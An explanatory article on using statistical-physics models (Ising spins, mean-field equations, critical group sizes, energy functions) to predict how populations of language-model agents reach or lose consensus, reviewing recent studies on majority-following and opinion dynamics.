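# Statistical mechanics and populations of AI agents: what physics-style models can and cannot predict

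## Spins, order parameters, energy functions and phase transitions

Statistical mechanics, a branch of physics, derives the behaviour of a large collection, such as the atoms in a magnet, from simple rules for its members. Since about 2024, researchers have applied it to groups of AI agents. An agent here is a language model or other program that repeatedly takes in what others did and then chooses an action or opinion. Developers already use groups of agents to debate answers to questions, judge texts as a panel and divide up research work.

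A thousand AI agents working on a yes-or-no question might agree, split into two camps, or swing from one side to the other. The practical question is whether anyone can predict the outcome without running the agents. Running them takes a lot of compute: *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Nobili, 2026) used about a billion model calls to study three small language models on square grids of at most 1,225 agents.

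Researchers take three main views on how to predict the behavior of a group of AI agents. The first is that a few fitted numbers are enough. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, fitted a single number to each model at each group size, and De Marzo said in ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* that every model they tested "obeys the same mathematical law, with only one number changing between them". El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, fitted several numbers and based their model on an energy function, which assigns a single number to each arrangement of the group. The agents' changes tend to lower that number. The second view emphasizes chance and group size. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found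 that early accidents can settle which of two words a small group adopts, while large groups that reach agreement always choose the same word. Researchers who hold the third view argue that agents with goals anticipate one another's moves, so predicting them requires game theory, the study of choices whose payoff depends on what others choose. Following the dispute requires some physics of magnets, which here needs little more than school algebra and one S-shaped function.

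### From agent to spin

In the simplest picture of a magnet each atom carries a spin, which points up or down. An agent that chooses between two options also has two states, so let s = +1 stand for "yes" and s = −1 for "no". The average opinion of N agents is then

m = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

Physicists use the term "order parameter" for a single number, like m, that summarises the whole group. If 700 of 1,000 agents favour yes, m = 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. An even split gives 0, and full agreement gives +1 or −1.

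The standard rule for an agent's next choice is

P(s = +1) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(Jm + h))]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that climbs from −1 to +1 and passes through 0 at 0. The coupling J measures how strongly the others' choices pull on the agent. The field h is the agent's own leaning, which remains when the others split evenly. The inverse noise β measures how reliably the agent follows the combined pull: at β = 0 it tosses a coin, and at very large β it always goes with the stronger side.

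With J = 1, no field, and the group of 700 against 300, each agent chooses yes with probability 0.77 when β = 1.5. This is higher than the majority's current share of 0.70, so the majority tends to grow. When β = 0.8, the probability is only 0.65, so the majority tends to shrink. The phase transition described below comes from this comparison between the probability of choosing yes and the majority's current share.

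Economists use the same formula, rearranged as P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2β(Jm + h))), as the logit rule of discrete choice. In this rule, a person adds a random taste to the value of each of two options and picks the one with the higher total. The economist cannot observe this taste, which plays the same part in the algebra as the physicist's noise. In *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*, Brock and Durlauf (2001) added conformity to the value, so an option is worth more to a person who expects more people to choose it. They found that when social interactions are stronger than a threshold, the average choice has several self-sustaining levels.

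The formula gives the frequency of each choice but not the reason for it. An agent could produce the same curve because it treats the crowd as evidence, because training has made it prone to agree, or because it is rewarded for matching others.

### The energy function

Ernst Ising published the model that bears his name in 1925, as a theory of magnetism in iron and similar metals. It assigns an energy to every arrangement of the spins:

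E = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ − Σᵢ hᵢ sᵢ

The first term sums over pairs of agents, with a factor of ½ because the double sum counts each pair twice. A pair with positive coupling lowers the energy when its members agree and raises it when they differ. A negative coupling does the reverse, so it describes two agents that tend to take opposite sides. The second term lowers the energy when an agent's choice matches its own leaning. El and colleagues interpret E as the total "social pressure" in a group, made up of agents' friction with each other and with their own personas.

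For example, suppose there are three agents with no fields, and every pair is coupled with J = 1. When all three agree, each pair contributes −1, so E = −3. If one disagrees with the other two, one pair contributes −1 and two contribute +1 each, so E = +1. Switching that agent to the majority's state lowers the energy by 4.

With all other agents held fixed, the energy terms that contain agent i sum to −sᵢfᵢ, where fᵢ = Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sⱼ + hᵢ is the total pull on that agent. Its two options therefore differ in energy by 2fᵢ. Statistical mechanics weights each option by exp(−βE), so the probability of +1 is ½ [1 + tanh(βfᵢ)]. This is the rule given earlier, with fᵢ in place of Jm + h. For the dissenter among three, the pull is 2, so it joins the majority with probability 0.98 at β = 1 and 0.73 at β = 0.25.

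In 1963 Roy Glauber turned this into a process in time by repeatedly picking one spin at random and applying the rule to it. If the couplings are symmetric, the group in the long run visits each arrangement with a probability proportional to exp(−βE). Energy favours agreement, but there are far more ways to be split than to agree, so the group does not simply settle into the lowest-energy arrangement. A thousand agents can all say yes in only one way, while they can split 500 to 500 in about 10²⁹⁹ ways. β sets the relative weight of energy and the number of arrangements.

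That long-run formula relies on a condition called detailed balance, under which every change of state happens as often forwards as backwards. If π(a) is the long-run share of time in arrangement a, and w(a→b) is the rate of passing from a to b, then π(a)·w(a→b) = π(b)·w(b→a) for every pair of arrangements. This condition can fail when two agents influence each other unequally. Suppose agent A wants to match B, while B wants to differ from A. Starting from (yes, yes), B switches to no, A follows, B switches back to yes, and A follows again. The pair has returned to its starting arrangement, so no energy function could have decreased at every step.

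The group's behaviour also depends on whether agents update in turn or simultaneously. If two agents with opposite opinions copy each other one at a time, they agree after a single move, but if they copy at the same instant, they swap opinions forever. El and colleagues, whose agents mostly update together, note that simultaneous updating can cause oscillations even in a system with an energy function. A good fit of the tanh curve to single choices therefore does not establish that the group has an energy function. Establishing that requires separate tests of the recorded moves.

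### The mean-field equation and its critical point

An exact treatment of a thousand two-state agents would have to account for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ arrangements. The mean-field approximation simplifies the problem by treating each agent as if it saw the group average instead of particular agents. In the Curie-Weiss model, where every agent sees every other with coupling J/(N − 1), the approximation becomes exact as the number of agents N grows. On a sparse network, the approximation ignores the tendency of neighbours to hold similar opinions.

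The derivation takes two steps. An agent's average state is the probability of +1 minus the probability of −1, which the choice rule makes equal to tanh(β(Jm + h)). If all agents follow the same rule, the average state of each is also the average of the group, so a settled group must satisfy

m = tanh(β(Jm + h))

When h = 0, an even split (m = 0) always solves the equation. Near zero, tanh(x) is almost equal to x, so the right-hand side starts with slope βJ and then flattens. If βJ is at most 1, the curve stays below the line y = m for every positive m, and the even split is the only solution. If βJ exceeds 1, the curve starts above that line and must cross it later, which gives two new solutions, one positive and one negative. The critical point is therefore βJ = 1. An abrupt change like this in group behaviour, as a parameter passes a critical value, is called a phase transition.

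With J = 1, one can follow the numbers on a calculator by feeding each m back into the right-hand side. At β = 0.8, a group that starts at m = 0.5 goes to 0.38, 0.29, 0.23, 0.18 and on towards zero. At β = 1.5, a group that starts at only 0.1 goes to 0.15, 0.22, 0.32, 0.44, 0.58, 0.70, and settles at 0.86. A group that starts at −0.1 settles at −0.86. The even split, m = 0, is still a solution, but it is unstable because the smallest imbalance grows. Even the ordered group is not unanimous. At m = 0.86, 93 per cent of the agents are on one side, and a few are always switching to the other side and back.

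### Small leanings and finite groups

A small field has a larger effect than its size suggests. The table gives the settled average opinion for J = 1 with no field and with a field of h = 0.05 towards yes.

| β | m when h = 0 | m when h = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | +0.66 or −0.66 | 0.74 |
| 1.5 | +0.86 or −0.86 | 0.89 or −0.82 |

Without a field, m stays at zero until β = 1 and then moves steeply away from zero. With the field, m climbs smoothly without a break at any β, which physicists call a crossover. The group greatly amplifies the agents' leaning. At β = 1.5, a lone agent with this leaning says yes 54 per cent of the time, while in a settled group that leans the same way, 94 per cent say yes.

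At β = 1.5 the opposite consensus also survives, so the outcome depends on the starting point. A group of a thousand that begins with 450 agents on yes ends up on yes, and one that begins with 400 stays on no. Once h exceeds about 0.14, the consensus on no disappears. These results assume that every agent has the same leaning. If leanings differ, physicists call the model a random-field model, and the transition changes.

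Finite size also blurs the transition. *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (Castellano, Fortunato and Loreto, 2007) stresses that a phase transition is rigorously defined only for infinitely many particles, and social groups have far fewer members than a lump of matter has particles. For eleven agents, we can calculate averages exactly by weighting each of the 2,048 arrangements by exp(−βE). Without a field, the average size of m, ignoring its sign, is 0.25 at β = 0, 0.45 at β = 0.8 and 0.82 at β = 1.5, compared with 0, 0 and 0.86 for an infinite group. A small group therefore appears to agree partly even when its members choose at random, and its average rises smoothly through β = 1, where the infinite group has its transition. Real debates among language models are also small. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) puts the usual number at about three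 to ten agents, and compares theoretical curves for 1,000 and 11 agents to show how the transition becomes less sharp in the smaller group.

Group size also affects how likely a majority is to reverse. A group that updates one agent at a time has to pass through a near-even split to go from yes to no. At β = 1.5, eleven agents spend about 3 per cent of their time in a near-even split, so reversals are common. A thousand agents would spend less than one part in 10⁵⁰ of their time at an even split, so a consensus, once formed, is practically permanent unless something outside the model changes it.

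### Susceptibility and universality

Susceptibility is the change in m per unit change in h, which measures how strongly the group average responds to a small push. In the mean-field equation, it equals β/(1 − βJ) for an evenly split group below the critical point. With J = 1, susceptibility is 1 at β = 0.5, 4 at β = 0.8 and 19 at β = 0.95, and it grows without limit as β approaches 1. Beyond the critical point it falls again, because a small push barely changes the average of a group locked into consensus.

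Researchers can also obtain the response without pushing the group, by watching how m fluctuates. In a system with detailed balance, the response to a push is proportional to the spontaneous fluctuations of m, so researchers find the noise level at which the fluctuations peak and take it as the transition point. De Nobili does this, as do El and colleagues, and both use the fluctuations of the size of m, ignoring its sign. If the sign were included, a sample containing groups that had reached consensus on opposite sides would have an average m near zero, and the formula would give a huge fluctuation even though m barely changes within each group. In a finite group the peak has a finite height. A peak alone does not prove a phase transition, since a crossover can also produce one.

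Universality is the finding that systems with different microscopic rules can have the same exponents near their critical points. In the mean-field model, m grows as the square root of βJ − 1 just above the critical point, and the exponent ½ stays the same when many details of the rule change. On a square grid, where each spin interacts with four neighbours, the peak of the susceptibility grows as the 7/4 power of the grid's side. The location of the critical point is not universal, and on that grid it is βJ ≈ 0.44, with J now counted per neighbour, whereas the mean-field formula would put it at 0.25.

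According to Castellano and colleagues, only features such as symmetries, the number of dimensions and conservation laws matter for large-scale behaviour. This is a strong reason to hope that crude models of complicated agents might work. The reason is weaker for language models than for magnets, because the relevant symmetry is between the two options, and language models are often biased towards one label. De Marzo and colleagues found such a strong bias towards "Yes" over "No" that they used meaningless letters instead and shuffled them.

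### Physics models of society before AI

Ideas first passed from the study of society to physics. According to Castellano and colleagues, nineteenth-century statistics of births, deaths and crimes showed that erratic individuals could produce steady totals. Maxwell and Boltzmann knew of this work, and it probably played a role when they stopped following single particles and described gases statistically. The Italian physicist Ettore Majorana wrote about the value of statistical laws for the social sciences in an article published in 1942. Wolfgang Weidlich designed the first physicist's model of opinions in 1971, and in 1982 Serge Galam and co-workers introduced the Ising model, with couplings for the influence between people and a magnetic field for propaganda or the cultural majority. Fortunato, in *Monte Carlo Simulations of Opinion Dynamics*, dates mathematical models of opinion back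 to the 1950s and credits much of the quantitative work to the psychologist Bibb Latané, whose theory of social impact relates the pressure on a person to the number, standing and closeness of those who exert it.

Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different" argued that knowing the laws for single particles does not enable anyone to reconstruct the behaviour of very many, because new regularities appear at each scale and need study in their own right. His main example was broken symmetry, which also occurs in the mean-field equation. The rule treats yes and no alike, but above the critical point the group must settle on one of them. Flint and colleagues apply Anderson's phrase to populations of language models and ask how many agents count as "more". Brock and Durlauf supported the model in a different way, by deriving the threshold from individuals' choices in a noncooperative economy,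 without appeal to magnets. They used it to explain, among other things, large differences between groups in yes-or-no behaviour.

Doubts about applying statistical physics to people are as old as the field. Castellano and colleagues concede that people, unlike atoms, are neither simple nor well understood, and that any model of social agents involves "a huge and unwarranted simplification". They also complain that physicists had proposed many models based on vague plausibility arguments and tested few of them against data. They limit their review to people who are "adaptive instead of rational" and emphasize communication rather than strategy, which leaves out the cases that game theorists care about.

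Language-model agents change the second of these complaints. A researcher can show the same language model a hundred different majorities, wiping its memory each time, and measure its choice rule directly, which is impossible with a person. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) therefore treats AI agents as a subject in their own right, apart from their use as stand-ins for humans. The simplification is still a problem, because an agent that reads arguments responds to more than the count of yes and no, and a spin model ignores the wording.

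### Temperatures and factors of two

The word "temperature" can confuse readers comparing papers because it has two meanings. In physics it means noise, 1/β. In a language model, it is a setting that controls how the next word is chosen. The model gives each possible next word a score, and the program divides the scores by the sampling temperature, T, before drawing a word at random. If an agent's answer were one word, and the scores shifted in proportion to the opinions it saw, the two temperatures would be proportional. Okawa assumes this by setting β = 1/T.

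Measurements do not generally support treating a model's sampling temperature as the equivalent of temperature in physics. De Marzo and colleagues tried sampling temperatures of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 and saw no substantial difference in how agents followed the majority. This is probably because some of the randomness came from the random names and shuffled labels in the prompts, which lowering the sampling temperature does not remove. De Nobili found that raising the sampling temperature weakens both the fitted coupling and the fitted field, at rates that differ between models, so its effect is not purely to add noise. El and colleagues avoid the problem by defining a separate temperature, which divides the exponent of the fitted rule and equals 1 for the group as observed.

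Differences in notation can also cause errors. Observed choices determine only the products βJ and βh, because doubling J and h while halving β leaves every probability unchanged. Authors therefore fix one quantity by convention, and the conventions differ. De Marzo and colleagues set J = 1 and report β. De Nobili reports βJ and βh, with J counted per neighbour. El and colleagues include the logit formula's factor of 2 in β, so their β is twice the one used above. They also write g for the field and h for the whole exponent.

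Omitting the factor of 2 can reverse a prediction. Suppose a logistic regression of agents' choices on the average opinion gives a slope of 1.6. The slope is 2βJ, so βJ is 0.8, which is below the critical point, and a large group without a leaning will stay split. Someone who mistook the slope for βJ would place the group above the critical point and expect consensus.

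## The case for simple laws: how strongly agents follow the majority

The simplest way to apply this physics is to reduce a language model to one number, measure it by querying single agents, and use it to calculate whether a group will agree. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) argued for this approach in *Large Language Model agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, using ten language models. *Science Advances* published a revised version in August 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. De Marzo and colleagues call the number the "majority force". It is the β of the choice rule, with J = 1 and no field.

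### The experiment

Each group consists of copies of one language model. Half start with the opinion k and half with the opinion z. At each step, a program picks one agent at random and shows it a list of all the other agents, with each one's random name and current opinion. The prompt calls the others "your friends" and asks which opinion the agent wants to support. It doesn't mention agreement or offer a reward for it. The agent remembers nothing from earlier steps and does not see its own current opinion. In a group of N agents, one unit of time is N steps, so each agent chooses once per unit on average.

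Randomly swapping the two letters between steps cancels a preference for one of them only if the preference is weak. When the opinions were "yes" and "no", the curve was still distorted despite the swapping, and agents sometimes failed to join even a unanimous group.

In groups of 50, agents running on Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agreed unanimously in all 20 runs, after about ten choices per agent. Groups running on Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never reached unanimity, and the absolute value of their average opinion stayed below 0.5. Groups running on Llama 3 70B reached it in only some runs.

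### One curve for nine of ten models

To explain these differences, De Marzo and colleagues measured how often an agent picks an opinion when the group's average is m. They fitted the results with the choice rule, which here reduces to

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

Suppose the group is split 60 to 40, so that m = 0.2. An agent with β = 1 then joins the majority with probability 0.60, and one with β = 3.75 with probability 0.82. When the researchers plotted the choices against βm instead of m, the curves of nine models overlapped. Physicists call this a collapse, and it suggests that the models differ in little other than β.

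The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which showed no measurable majority force and leaned slightly against small majorities. The University of Konstanz's press release on AlphaGalileo, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, leaves this out and says all ten models tended to follow the majority.

The collapse is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks. Swapping the letters forces the measured curve to treat both options alike, so it must pass through one half at m = 0. Fitting a separate β for each model lines up the slopes, so the collapse tests only how the curve bends and whether it reaches 0 and 1 at the ends. The fit also sometimes failed when the prompt was reworded. Of five versions, tanh fit Llama 3 70B poorly on two and Claude 3.5 Sonnet poorly on one, though less severely.

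A follow-up with newer models and meaningful opinions provides better support. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 100 pairs such as "cats" and "dogs" or "globalism" and "nationalism". They added a field h to the formula to account for the models' preferences rather than trying to remove them, and the tanh curve then fitted almost every combination of model and pair. The formula now has two parameters instead of one, and h has to be measured separately for each question.

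### Why full agreement needs more than β = 1

De Marzo and colleagues define consensus as every agent holding the same opinion. A few agents keep switching sides even above the critical point, so consensus requires a β larger than the critical value.

Consider a group in which everyone agrees, so m = 1. The next agent to choose defects with probability

1 − P(1) = 1 / (1 + exp(2β)) ≈ exp(−2β)

With N agents, the average number of dissenters is therefore about N exp(−2β). Full agreement is common only if this number is below 1, which means

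β > β_t ≈ (ln N) / 2

The threshold β_t is about 2.0 for N = 50 and about 3.5 for N = 1,000. At β = 3.5, each of the thousand agents defects about once in every thousand choices.

De Marzo and colleagues derive the threshold differently. They treat m as fluctuating around its settled value and find the β at which that value plus one standard deviation reaches 1. Solving their condition exactly gives (ln 2N)/2, or 3.8 for a thousand agents. They drop the 2 inside the logarithm, which lowers the result to 3.5. The difference matters little because the threshold is not sharp. At β_t, a group is unanimous roughly 37 per cent of the time.

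The two thresholds separate three regimes. A group of 1,000 agents stays close to an even split at β = 0.8. At β = 2 it settles on one opinion, but at any moment about 21 agents hold the other. At β = 4 the average number of dissenters is 0.3, so the group is usually unanimous.

### How long agreement takes

Each agent that chooses replaces its old opinion, which on average was m, with a new one that averages tanh(βm). The group's average therefore changes at the rate

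dm/dt = tanh(βm) − m

Near an even split the right-hand side is about (β − 1)m, so a small imbalance grows exponentially when β is above 1. Chance soon produces an imbalance of about 1/√N, which takes about (ln N)/(2(β − 1)) units of time to grow into a clear majority. After that, almost every remaining dissenter switches the next time the program picks it. The number of dissenters therefore falls by a factor of e, about 2.7, in each unit of time, and going from N/2 dissenters to none takes roughly ln N units. The estimated time for both stages together grows as ln N, and with β = 3.75 it is about 5 units for 100 agents and 7.5 for 1,000. Krapivsky and Redner (2003), in *Dynamics of Majority Rule in Two-State Interacting Spins Systems*, found that the time to consensus also grows as ln N in a simpler model, in which small random groups adopt their local majority.

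When β is below β_t, the group can become unanimous only if all its dissenters happen to rejoin the majority at the same time. The chance of finding no dissenters is about exp(−N exp(−2β)), so at a fixed β the waiting time for unanimity grows exponentially with N. At β = 2, a group of 100 is unanimous about an eighth of the time, and a group of 1,000 about three-billionths of the time.

Both patterns appeared in the simulations. Groups of up to 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents took about as long to agree as the spins in a Curie-Weiss magnet with β = 3.75 take to align, although the researchers could afford only one run with 1,000 agents. For Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o, the time to agree grew slowly with group size at first, then very steeply.

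This design favors the simple law because every agent sees the whole group, which is when the mean-field approximation is most accurate. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, replaced language-model agents with fitted formulas that take little compute and worked out when the substitution succeeds. If all agents react to the same group-wide figure, the error shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of agents, but if separate communities see different figures, part of the error remains however large the group becomes.

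### The critical group size

If β were the same at every group size, the largest group that could agree would have about exp(2β) members. But De Marzo and colleagues found that β falls as groups grow, while the threshold (ln N)/2 rises. The two curves cross at the critical group size, N_c.

| Model (release tested) | Critical group size |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (April 2024) | about 30 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | about 80 |
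| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | about 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | above 1,000, the largest size tested |

These figures come from the April 2025 preprint, and ScienceAlert gives the same ones for the published version. The first version of the preprint used a threshold of β = 1, which gave limits of about 50 agents for Llama 3 70B and 150 for GPT-4o, described there as upper bounds. Requiring unanimity therefore lowers the limit by almost half. The limit is also gradual, since Llama 3 70B still reached full agreement in some runs with 50 agents.

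Under the fitted formula, one side keeps a clear majority as long as β is above 1, and the dissenters are a small, constantly changing set of agents. If β drops below 1, the group is evenly split, but the agents have no memory and keep changing sides, so no lasting factions form. AlphaGalileo instead describes a group above its limit as splitting into two factions that each stick to their decision.

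De Marzo told Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, that "a single measured number is enough" to predict how a group of a given model will behave, but this is true only at one group size. Because β changes with N, a value measured with lists of 50 opinions does not predict what a thousand agents will do. That requires measuring the curve again with lists of a thousand. The weakening seen in large groups also does not extend to every kind of interaction. In naming games, where agents meet in random pairs, larger populations became more predictable, according to NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen.

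### Why the majority force weakens

β might fall in large groups simply because agents miscount the long lists they have to read. De Marzo and colleagues tested this by giving the models a sequence of k's and z's and asking which letter was more frequent, without mentioning friends or opinions. The hardest version had 501 letters, between 40 and 60 per cent of them k. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered correctly 80 per cent of the time, GPT-4o 76 per cent and GPT-4 Turbo 75 per cent. GPT-3.5 Turbo had ignored majorities in the opinion task, yet it was slightly better at finding them than the two models that had followed them. The researchers concluded that the limit comes from the social nature of the prompt and not just from poor counting.

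Itkin measured β again in 2026, with the same prompt and six models, and reached a different conclusion. When Itkin added the tally of opinions to the prompt, GPT-4o's β no longer fell with group size, which suggests that the decline came from difficulty reading the list. However, β also stayed level when Itkin kept the list and asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common. The two studies are compatible if GPT-4o can find the majority in a long list when that is the task, but does so less reliably when choosing which opinion to support. If so, developers could change a group's critical size just by showing agents a vote count instead of a list of votes.

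The fall in β may also be a feature of older models. All ten models in the original study date from 2023 or the first half of 2024. Itkin found no fall for Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek's chat model. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues found that β stayed the same or rose slightly for Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini in groups of 20 to 500. They used meaningful opinions instead of letters, so the two sets of results are not strictly comparable, but they did not find the fall in β that leads to a critical group size.

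Even if β stays steady as a group grows, the group can still become too large to be unanimous. Itkin treats a group as able to agree at any size if β stays above 1, and DeepSeek's chat model, with a β of about 1.9, meets that condition. By the stricter standard of De Marzo and colleagues, groups with this β would usually contain dissenters once they had more than about 45 members. The measurements differ even with the same threshold of β = 1, since Itkin puts GPT-4o's limit at about 900, six times the figure in the first preprint. Itkin acknowledges that the method overestimates β in small groups and does not claim to match the earlier values.

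### Model capability and Dunbar's number

De Marzo and colleagues argue that more capable models follow the majority more strongly. At N = 50, the correlation between β and a model's score on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) was 0.76. MMLU tests knowledge and problem-solving with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, and does not involve other agents.

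With only ten models, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.76 runs from about 0.25 to 0.94, and the models are not independent, because they come from only three families. The link between MMLU and critical group size rests on at most eight models. The researchers did not vary the group size for Claude 3 Opus because doing so was too expensive, and they left GPT-4 off the plot because it would have coincided with GPT-4 Turbo. The first version of the preprint fitted an exponential curve to at most six of the eight, since GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lay far above it. In the slides *Network structures and collective behavior of AI agents*, Garcia asks whether there are "two different scalings". The preprint's abstract says that the critical size grows "exponentially" with capability, while the abstract in *Science Advances* says "rapidly".

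The trend was similar on five other benchmarks, but this adds little evidence because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. Comparing a larger and a smaller model from the same family is more informative, because the two share much of their training. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues did this for three families. The larger model usually had the higher β, but the difference was pronounced only for Qwen2.5.

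The comparison with humans uses Dunbar's number. In 1992 the anthropologist Robin Dunbar reported that primates with a relatively larger neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, live in larger groups. Extending this trend to humans predicts groups of about 150 people. De Marzo and colleagues place humans at about 200 on their plot of critical group sizes, close to the curve for the simpler models. They describe the strongest models as going beyond human scale.

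Dunbar's number and the agents' critical size have little in common. Dunbar's number estimates how many relationships a person can maintain, and the limit is usually explained by the mental effort of keeping track of who is who. The agents have no relationships to keep track of, because they remember nothing and their friends have random names. Their critical size is the largest group that becomes unanimous about a letter. The researchers did not give people the same task, so the study has no human measurement to compare with the agents'. De Marzo qualified the broader claim, telling Dolan that majority-following is "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself".

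### Agreement on the wrong option

Agents that reliably follow the majority will also follow it when its choice is bad. ScienceAlert gives the example of agents that write software together and keep choosing an inefficient function because it is already common in the code.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues showed how this can happen to agents that would each choose differently alone. They gave 50 agents running on Gemma 3 27B a choice between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly split always settled on self-identification. When 45 of the 50 agents started on biological sex classification (m = −0.8), virtually every group stayed with it. When the choice was between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the groups settled on renewable energy from any starting point. The researchers use the term "collective misalignment" when a group holds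 the opposite of the view it would reach from an even start, as in the first experiment. The term does not imply that the view is harmful, and the pairs they tested include pizza and pasta.

The mean-field equation predicts which pairs carry this risk. A majority can hold out against the agents' own leaning if β is above 1 and the size of h is below

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. More than 60 per cent of the pairs met this condition for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini. To check the prediction, the researchers took 20 random pairs for each of the nine models and started groups with 95 per cent of the agents on the side they would not normally choose. The formula correctly separated the pairs for which the groups stayed there from those for which they returned.

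The majority force that lets large groups agree also makes this problem worse. At β = 3, a majority can override a leaning of up to 0.43, about three times the limit at β = 1.5.

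## The case for energy functions: predicting opinion changes in groups of agents

The majority force describes identical agents that all see the whole group. In many real systems, agents have different roles, and each reads messages from only a few others and trusts some of them more than the rest. El and colleagues tried to predict the behaviour of such groups agent by agent, using an energy function like the one in Ising's model of magnets. They ran more than 10,000 groups and concluded that the collective behaviour of AI agents follows "compact and predictive dynamical laws", the most ambitious claim of this kind so far.

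### Friends, opponents and personas

A standard group has 32 agents that answer one two-option question over eight rounds. They all run on the same small language model (GPT-4o-mini, Gemma-3n-E4B, Qwen3.5-9B or Llama-3.1-8B). Forty questions are competition mathematics problems with one right and one wrong answer, the wrong one supplied by Claude Opus 4.8. The other twenty are political statements that agents agree or disagree with, such as "Mandatory vaccination violates bodily autonomy". Running the sixty questions on ten networks, four times with each model, produces 9,600 groups, and the remaining groups come from additional tests.

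Every agent has its own persona. For political statements, the persona is a short profile of a real survey respondent, including age, region, income, politics and temperament. For mathematics, it is a kind of expertise, which the prompt supplies by showing each agent the worked solution to a different problem.

A fixed network determines who writes to whom. Each tie is friendly or unfriendly in both directions, and an agent has 3.5 ties on average. In each round, all agents vote, then each writes a two-sentence message with its position and one reason. The recipient sees the message under one of two headings, one for sources it tends to agree with and one for sources it tends to disagree with. It then votes again based on its persona, the question and the latest messages. The prompt omits the agent's own earlier votes, and on mathematics questions the agent must give a gut answer without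 any working.

The researchers asked all 32 agents each candidate question eight times and kept the questions with the most varied answers, because messages cannot change much when every agent is certain from the start. The groups therefore begin undecided partly because of how the questions were chosen.

### Net opinion and conviction

To measure how firmly an agent holds its opinion, El and colleagues take five votes from it in each round and average them. The result, ō, is −1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 or 1, and its sign is the agent's state s. Two numbers then summarise a group of N agents:

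net opinion n = (ō₁ + ō₂ + … + ō_N) / N

conviction c = (ō₁² + ō₂² + … + ō_N²) / N

Net opinion, n, is the order parameter m with graded votes. On its own, it cannot distinguish a group of undecided agents from one split between two firmly held positions. Suppose 16 agents vote yes five times out of five and 16 vote no five times out of five. Then n = 0 and conviction, c, is 1, which the researchers call polarization. If the two halves lean the same ways but only by three votes to two, n is still 0 but c falls to 0.04, which they call indifference. Consensus means that both c and the size of n are high. Agents that voted by coin toss would have a c of about 0.2, since the average of five tosses is never exactly zero.

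The researchers set the boundaries between these regimes separately for each model and question type, so that each regime holds a third of all observations. For GPT-4o-mini on political statements, any group with a conviction below 0.96 counts as indifferent, even if nine agents in ten give the same answer all five times and the rest do so four times. A committed group of the same model counts as a consensus once about 69 per cent of its agents are on one side, whereas Gemma's groups on mathematics need near unanimity. The share of observations in each regime therefore means little, but the direction of change is informative. Conviction rose over the rounds for every model and both question types, and indifference increasingly gave way to consensus.

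Some groups lost or reversed a clear initial majority, as many as 11 to 12 per cent with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen. On mathematics problems, more groups switched from the wrong answer to the right one than the other way round, for all four models. Llama's groups also drifted towards one answer label regardless of its content. The share answering +1 fell from 39 to 16 per cent, although +1 was correct for half of the mathematics problems.

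Three of the four models drifted to the right on political statements. Agreeing was the left-wing answer to six of the twelve statements and the right-wing answer to the other six, so a habit of agreeing would cancel out. The share of groups with a right-leaning majority rose from 75 to 96 per cent for Gemma, from 52 to 67 for Qwen and from 30 to 37 for GPT-4o-mini, while Llama stayed near 53. Each figure comes from 480 groups, but they all discussed the same twelve statements, so a different twelve might well give a different drift. The cause is also unclear, because agents that persuade one another and agents that share a leaning can produce the same movement. De Nobili tried to solve this problem with agents on a grid.

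### From social pressure to an update rule

The model uses the Ising energy as its measure of social pressure, with J = +1 for a friendly tie, −1 for an unfriendly one and 0 for none. The probability that agent i votes +1 is then

P(sᵢ = +1) = σ(β Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sⱼ + gᵢ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Here gᵢ is the agent's own leaning, equal to 2βh in the notation used earlier.

This version has a single coupling, β, and often failed. On mathematics with Qwen and on politics with Llama, its predictions were about as good as guessing. The rule assumes that agents move away from opponents exactly as strongly as they move towards friends. But when the prompt described a source as one the agent tends to disagree with, most agents still usually moved towards that source's opinion, though less strongly than towards a friend's.

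El and colleagues therefore split the coupling into three parts. One (β₀) is the effect of any tie, another (β⁺) the extra pull of a friendly tie, and the last (β⁻) the push of an unfriendly one. Only two combinations of these affect the predictions, so the rule is easier to read as

P(sᵢ = +1) = σ(F × sum of friends' votes + U × sum of opponents' votes + gᵢ)

with F = β₀ + β⁺ and U = β₀ − β⁻. The fitted values are as follows.

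| Model | F, maths | U, maths | F, politics | U, politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.03 | 0.18 | 3.00 | −0.47 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 1.25 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
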